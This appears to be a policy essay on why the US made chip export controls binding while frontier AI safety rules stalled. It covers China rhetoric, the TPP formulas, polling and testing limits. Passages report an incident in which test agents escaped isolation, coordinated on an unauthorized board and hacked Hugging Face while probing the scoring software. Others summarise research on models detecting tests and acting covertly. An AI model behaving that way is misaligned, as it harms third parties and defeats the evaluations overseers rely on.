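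Lawmakers have also accepted that models are dangerous without backing emergency measures. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought in 2023 that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." His proposal for a federal licensing body did not become law.

A June 2025 hearing of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party shows how much easier it was to act on the foreign threat. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi first said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was sending American data to the party, then played a clip from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight an AI army that has escaped their control (U.S. Congress, 2025). But the bill he announced that day would only stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models, and would do nothing about an American model that escaped control.

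### What researchers have found in hearings and policy texts

The closest study of how Congress talks about AI safety covers six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted about 15 hours of testimony by theme, usually a few lines at a time. She found three ideas that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing the nation's values and interests. She calls the third idea "AI nationalism".

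Some witnesses used this idea against regulation. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. William Dally, a senior Nvidia executive, said the government had to balance security concerns against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce its ruling party's values.

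Leach's study shows that senators heard this argument early, but not how much it influenced them. She gives examples instead of counting how often each theme appeared, and the hearings she studied all came from one subcommittee. Her witness counts are also inconsistent. She says 21 people testified, but describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, used software to sort testimony from 28 AI hearings in 2023 by topic. Its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) reports stark differences between the parties and a shift in Congress over the year, from discussing a new federal agency to discussing narrower rules for particular uses of AI. The group has an interest in lighter regulation, but its account of that shift is consistent with what Congress did afterward.

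*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measured which words appeared close together in official AI policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China, published between 2023 and 2025. In the American texts, "risk" had the most connections to other words, and the most influential terms included education, employment and finance. "Safety" appeared near words such as "robustness" and "reliability". The American texts therefore mostly treated AI as a source of risks to manage in each industry rather than as an emergency.

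None of these studies tests whether naming China made members of Congress more likely to support a rule. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) uses a much larger collection of speeches, more than 1.5 million from 33 national parliaments, to study the politics of AI and work. The same collection might allow such a test.

### How one rival served both sides

Politicians and companies used competition with China to argue for chip controls and against domestic AI safety rules. Chip controls are meant to slow China down, while safety rules might slow American developers. Someone who thinks a small lead in AI is very valuable could therefore reasonably support the controls and oppose the rules.

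The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, writes that industry has used the idea of an AI arms race to resist domestic regulation since the mid-2010s, before the chip controls began. This idea was a main argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad AI accountability bill.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects more recent examples. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. That March, OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google also cited national security when it asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei said that AI was a grave threat, but that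 pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

By 2026, members of both parties were using the AI race to support policies they already wanted. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes Republicans citing it to argue for coal power, faster permits and waivers of environmental rules for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, cited it to attack Trump's chip sales. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used it to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. New Kerala (2026) reports that in June several Republican senators said restricting American companies too aggressively could benefit Chinese competitors.

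Some people even cited the race with China as a reason to sell it chips. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Jensen Huang of Nvidia made the same case more politely. Both men agreed with supporters of chip controls that China was the rival, but they thought dependence on American chips would hold it back more than a shortage would.

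Abiri argues that fear of losing the race is a bad reason to drop safety rules. He writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so any time gained by cutting rules would soon be worth little. Supporters of the race argument could conclude instead that a country with such a small lead can't risk slowing down. His figures show that a lead is hard to keep, but not whether a short one is worth having.

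Others doubt that China is in the same race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of two countries racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Chinese leaders do talk about competition, and Abiri notes that Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies. But a country can want to lead in AI without racing to build superintelligence, so Xi's remarks don't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh.

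### Does China regulate its own AI?

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that China has regulated AI for years, although the race argument against safety rules often assumes that it leaves its developers alone. They add that every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By the end of 2025, more than 700 large models had registered. China's AI industry has moved quickly despite this requirement, which the United States does not have.

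An obvious objection is that China's rules mainly control what AI systems say. Guo and Zhang found that the most influential terms in the Chinese policy texts were about generated content and how to label it. The July 2023 rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", and Abiri notes that the final version dropped an earlier draft's plan for blanket licensing. The rules apply only to products for the public, so a company could develop a dangerous model and use it internally without being reviewed under them. A model could also avoid every forbidden political subject and still help someone attack a power grid.

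This rejoinder is right about the purpose of China's rules, but it only partly supports the race argument, which depends on how much the rules slow developers down. Any review takes time, whatever it is looking for. The 700 registrations show that Chinese companies can develop models rapidly under a system of review before release, so a similar duty might not severely slow American companies. But a serious test for hacking or weapons abilities may take much longer than a content check.

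Some American developers have changed their minds. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, leading laboratories argued for years that they couldn't slow down because China wouldn't. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding tests before release and for government power to block unsafe models. Many in Washington kept using the older argument about China.

### What did the public want?

Perhaps Congress and the President simply did what voters wanted. Most Americans distrust China, but most also want rules for AI, as surveys by Pew and Gallup found in 2025. Roll Call reports related surveys by RAND, Quinnipiac University and NBC News, and Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the November 2026 elections. The questions were quite different:

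| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, spring 2025 | Opinion of China | 77% unfavorable; 33% called China an enemy |
| RAND, spring 2025 | American leadership in AI | 37% called it "critical" |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favor |
| NBC News, February and March 2026 | Which party would handle AI well | 33% neither, 20% Republicans, 19% Democrats |
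| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Concern about AI | 80% concerned |
| Exit poll, November 2026 | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

The Gallup result is the most relevant to safety rules because respondents who chose rules had been told that AI might develop more slowly, which is what the race argument warns about. But people who support rules in general may not support a particular law. In RAND's survey, 37% called American leadership critical, and the other 63% may still have thought it important.

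People can support a policy without caring enough to base their vote on it. In April 2026 Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll in New Jersey, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen candidates "running hard" on AI regulation and safety. Neither party was clearly trusted on AI, so neither had an obvious reason to make it a main issue.

By November, far more voters (56%) said AI had affected their choice. But the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, so it doesn't show how many were thinking about dangerous models. Cassino had found that voters partly blamed data centers for higher energy prices, and on election day voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Many of the 56% could therefore have been thinking about their electricity bills.

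Public support probably isn't enough to produce a law, since Congress hasn't passed an AI safety law despite public support for one. Public opinion doesn't explain the chip controls either. BIS prepared the 2022 rule mostly in private, so voters could hardly have demanded it, and Trump loosened the controls in 2025 even though most Americans had an unfavorable view of China. Distrust of China may have made it safer for politicians to support the controls, but it didn't determine what they did.

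### Two shocks in 2026

Two events in the second half of 2026 allow a rough comparison. In one, American AI systems caused harm with no foreign adversary involved, and the other had a suspected Chinese link.

The first was the attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and was supposed to keep them isolated from each other. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

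Members of Congress responded with bills. Crowell & Moring lists one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and another by Representative Lori Trahan that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Josh Gottheimer proposed federal standards for using agents securely. None had become law by early December. The main federal response was the voluntary White House Accord of September 29, which came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

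The second shock came on October 29, when the *New York Times* linked Megaspeed to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. BIS issued its binding rule on remote access to chips 18 days later.

OpenAI had acknowledged its agents' role in the first case, while the allegations against Megaspeed were still unproven. The better-established harm led to a voluntary agreement, and the suspected one was followed by a binding rule. This is what the theory of securitization would predict, but several other differences could explain it:

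- **Legal authority:** BIS could issue its rule under ECRA and put it into effect within three days. No agency had a comparable power to make developers contain their agents.
- **Preparation:** BIS had been working on remote access for a long time, and Congress already had chip bills with broad support. Lawmakers had also drafted frontier safety provisions before the Hugging Face attack, but they disagreed about preemption and still needed votes in Congress.
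- **The election:** The Accord came five weeks before the midterms. BIS issued its rule 13 days after them, when Republicans had just lost both chambers and Democrats were promising investigations.
- **Pressure on the Commerce Department:** Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers criticized Lutnick for not acting against Megaspeed sooner. House Democrats also began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced him. He had good reason to look tough on chips quickly.
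- **The scandal itself:** Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned. His affair and its consequences would have attracted attention in any industry.

Legal authority is the hardest of these factors to separate from the effect of having a named adversary. The order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that a foreign threat can make officials act quickly on models as well as chips. But describing the danger as foreign access also gave them a law to act under, so that case can't show whether fear of foreigners or the available statute mattered more.

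The Megaspeed case also shows that a suspected Chinese link wasn't enough on its own to put a company on the Entity List. American authorities had an adversary, a suspect and a suitable law for about two years, but BIS didn't list Megaspeed until the case became a public scandal.

### Cases that don't fit

A named adversary was not enough to keep controls strict, since the Trump administration resumed H20 sales to China in 2025. It announced the decision the same month it published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover. Security experts, including former officials from Trump's first term, protested in a letter to Lutnick that the sales endangered America's military and economic lead. Security officials and technology executives both wanted the United States to beat China, but Phenomenal World explains the dispute as a split between the officials, who wanted to deny China the chips,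 and the executives, who wanted to sell them.

Congress can also pass binding rules on AI without a foreign adversary. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The abuse had identifiable victims, and the bill had support from both parties. But the law regulates people who publish the images and platforms that host them, and doesn't require AI developers to test their models.

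In April 2024, four senators cited foreign adversaries as a reason for AI safety rules. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most powerful models, under which developers would have needed a license before releasing a frontier model. They warned that foreign adversaries and other malicious actors could use AI to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. At a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing during the same Congress, one speaker complained that members had paid less attention to such catastrophic risks, including AI that helped terrorists develop unconventional weapons.

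Romney and his colleagues turned their proposal into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, in December 2024. It expired weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired. A bill introduced that late had little chance, but the next Congress didn't pass a similar one either.

The senators' proposal named foreign adversaries, but it would have regulated American developers, so opponents could still argue that it would help China. That argument is harder to make against chip controls, which deny China something it wants. Nvidia had to argue instead that selling chips to China would serve American interests better, and it didn't persuade a president of that until 2025.

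## Are chips easier to regulate than AI models?

Chips are easier to regulate than AI models when a rule has to separate permitted products from forbidden ones. BIS can do that by calculating a chip's performance, while there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe. This helps explain why the United States has no safety standard for models, but not why Congress hasn't required developers to report accidents, since a reporting rule wouldn't need such a test.

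### Objects and files

A chip is a physical object, and few companies can design or make the best ones. Stanford figures for late 2025, cited in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, attribute 96% of the world's AI computing capacity to chips from Nvidia (67%), Google (18%) and Amazon (11%). Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet tools that print the finest circuits, and they cost more than $100 million each, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). A government with influence over these companies can therefore affect most of the supply.

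A model's weights are a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost, and a developer that publishes it can't get it back. If these differences between models and chips explain why chip controls became binding while model safety rules stalled, the United States would probably have controlled chips first regardless of who lobbied against it or which country it feared.

Copying model weights matters less when developers keep them on their own servers, as most leading American developers do with their best models. Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours in June 2026, and Nvidia could not have recalled its chips that quickly. There are also few frontier developers, and BIS estimated in 2024 that there were at most 15.

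### How BIS measures a chip

BIS's main measure, total processing performance (TPP), combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of "multiply-accumulate" steps per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of the work of running a neural network. Chipmakers count this step as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. Their published speeds already include it, so anyone with a datasheet can use a simpler version:

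TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts speed without the shortcut, and a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet says that this is half as fast. So the calculation is

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

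The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. With 64-bit numbers, it performs only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288. BIS uses the highest TPP, so a chipmaker can't avoid the rule by choosing a number format that gives a lower one.

BIS's main licensing threshold covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times that. BIS set the threshold in 2023 and kept it in the AI Diffusion Rule (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025).

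The November 2026 rule on data centers adds up the TPP of all the chips that a data center makes available to covered companies. Its limit is 12 million, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

A data center could therefore provide at most 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reaches the same result and calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 B300s, would also exceed it.

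### Designing to the number

A published threshold also tells a chip designer how fast a chip can be without needing a license. Nvidia used the 2022 rule this way when it slowed the links between its chips. In 2023 BIS replaced link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. The new rule set two bands for data-center chips:

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
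|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" in which exporters had to notify BIS before exporting a chip, and BIS might restrict it later.

Nvidia kept its H20 chip just below two limits, so it fell outside both bands. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 short of the lower band's first row. Its die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 2.9, below the second row's threshold of 3.2.

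TPP also doesn't measure memory, which was the H20's strength. AI Frontiers cites reports that China legally imported about 1 million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. By comparison, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

When BIS loosened its policy in January 2026, it added a memory limit. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names AMD's MI325X as an example of a chip that qualifies, and National Law Review puts that chip's TPP at 20,919, just inside the limit. BIS seems to have chosen the TPP limit to fit chips it was willing to approve. Officials could use a formula to calculate the MI325X's TPP, but they still had to decide how much computing power China should have.

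### Using a chip without owning it

Export controls are harder to apply when a company rents computing power, because no chip has to cross a border. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler told Congress this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls.

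Chinese companies may also have acquired restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report in which a person in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had moved this way in about a year. The estimate comes from one unnamed source, but even a much smaller number would be a serious leak.

To stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips, the November 2026 rule had to cover a data center's customers as well as its chips. National Law Review notes that the rule leaves out data centers inside the United States because their chips have never been exported. On that reading, a Chinese company can still rent chips there.

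### Models have a number too

The main frontier safety bills also use a numerical threshold, 10^26 operations, to determine which developers they cover. This threshold counts operations over the whole training run, whereas TPP measures what a chip can do in one second. A developer can estimate its total from the number of chips it used, their speed and how long they ran.

Suppose a developer trains with 16-bit numbers on H100s that run at 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip performs

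989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations.

The developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach the safety threshold of 10^26 operations in that time, so no company could pass it without noticing. With the 757 chips that fit under the November limit, the developer would need more than ten years.

BIS set the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights at 10^26 operations (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025).

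The number of operations used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its danger, as Governor Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047. Total processing performance (TPP) was also an imperfect guide to a chip's usefulness, and BIS revised its test when Nvidia exposed the weaknesses. Congress could let an agency revise a threshold for models in the same way, so deciding which developers to cover is not the main obstacle.

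### What "adequately safe" would mean

Deciding what a covered company must do is harder. A chip exporter has to apply for a license, which BIS can refuse. BIS doesn't need to show that the chip itself is dangerous, because it is judging who will use the chip and for what. A rule that lets developers release only "adequately safe" models needs some way to decide which models qualify.

Testers can already measure whether a model finds software flaws, answers questions about pathogens or resists known jailbreaks. A bad result is strong evidence of danger, but a good one may mean only that the testers didn't find the right prompt. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the Fable 5 jailbreak after weeks of government testing.

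Models can also behave differently in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped write, found that models had become more likely to tell the two apart. It warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model was also more likely to recognize that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

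Experts also disagree about what a test should look for. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, said that expert views on whether people might lose control of AI systems ranged from implausible to likely. Experts who think it likely would want tests for deception and self-copying, which those who think it implausible might consider a waste of time.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that testing or training a model can prevent much misuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. They would focus more on defenses outside the model, such as better email security. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants binding tests before release. Both positions can be partly right, since email filters help against fraud but would do little about a model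 that escaped its developer's control.

### Can the government require safety before it can measure it?

Congress has regulated products before scientists agreed on how to test them. In 1938, years before randomized trials became routine, it required drug companies to give the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Regulators and researchers improved the tests afterward. Congress could similarly require AI developers to make a case that a model is safe and let an agency reject weak cases.

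BIS's licensing also relies on judgment. Under the November rule, BIS will review data centers case by case, but Legal 500 notes that the agency hasn't said which factors it will consider. The government can therefore run a binding system without a precise standard for approval, as long as the law allows officials that much discretion.

An AI safety agency would probably lack BIS's exemption from ordinary court review, so without an agreed safety test, it might struggle to defend in court a refusal to approve a model. Testing models for safety is technically difficult, and existing law makes that difficulty matter more than it would for chips.

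### Duties that need no safety standard

A developer can report that its model broke into another company's computers even if people disagree about how safe a model should be. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised. These duties require definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident, but lawmakers have written workable ones, as in California's SB 53.

BIS's 2024 reporting proposal and most of the FRONTIER Act's duties didn't need a safety standard either, but neither the proposal nor the bill had become binding federal law by early December 2026.

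California adopted a reporting duty and the federal government did not. Technical difficulty can't explain the difference, because models are no easier for a state to inspect. The difficulty may still have weakened support for a reporting duty, since lawmakers might see little point in collecting test results that experts interpret differently. But incident reports are useful even when the tests are poor, because they show what the tests missed.
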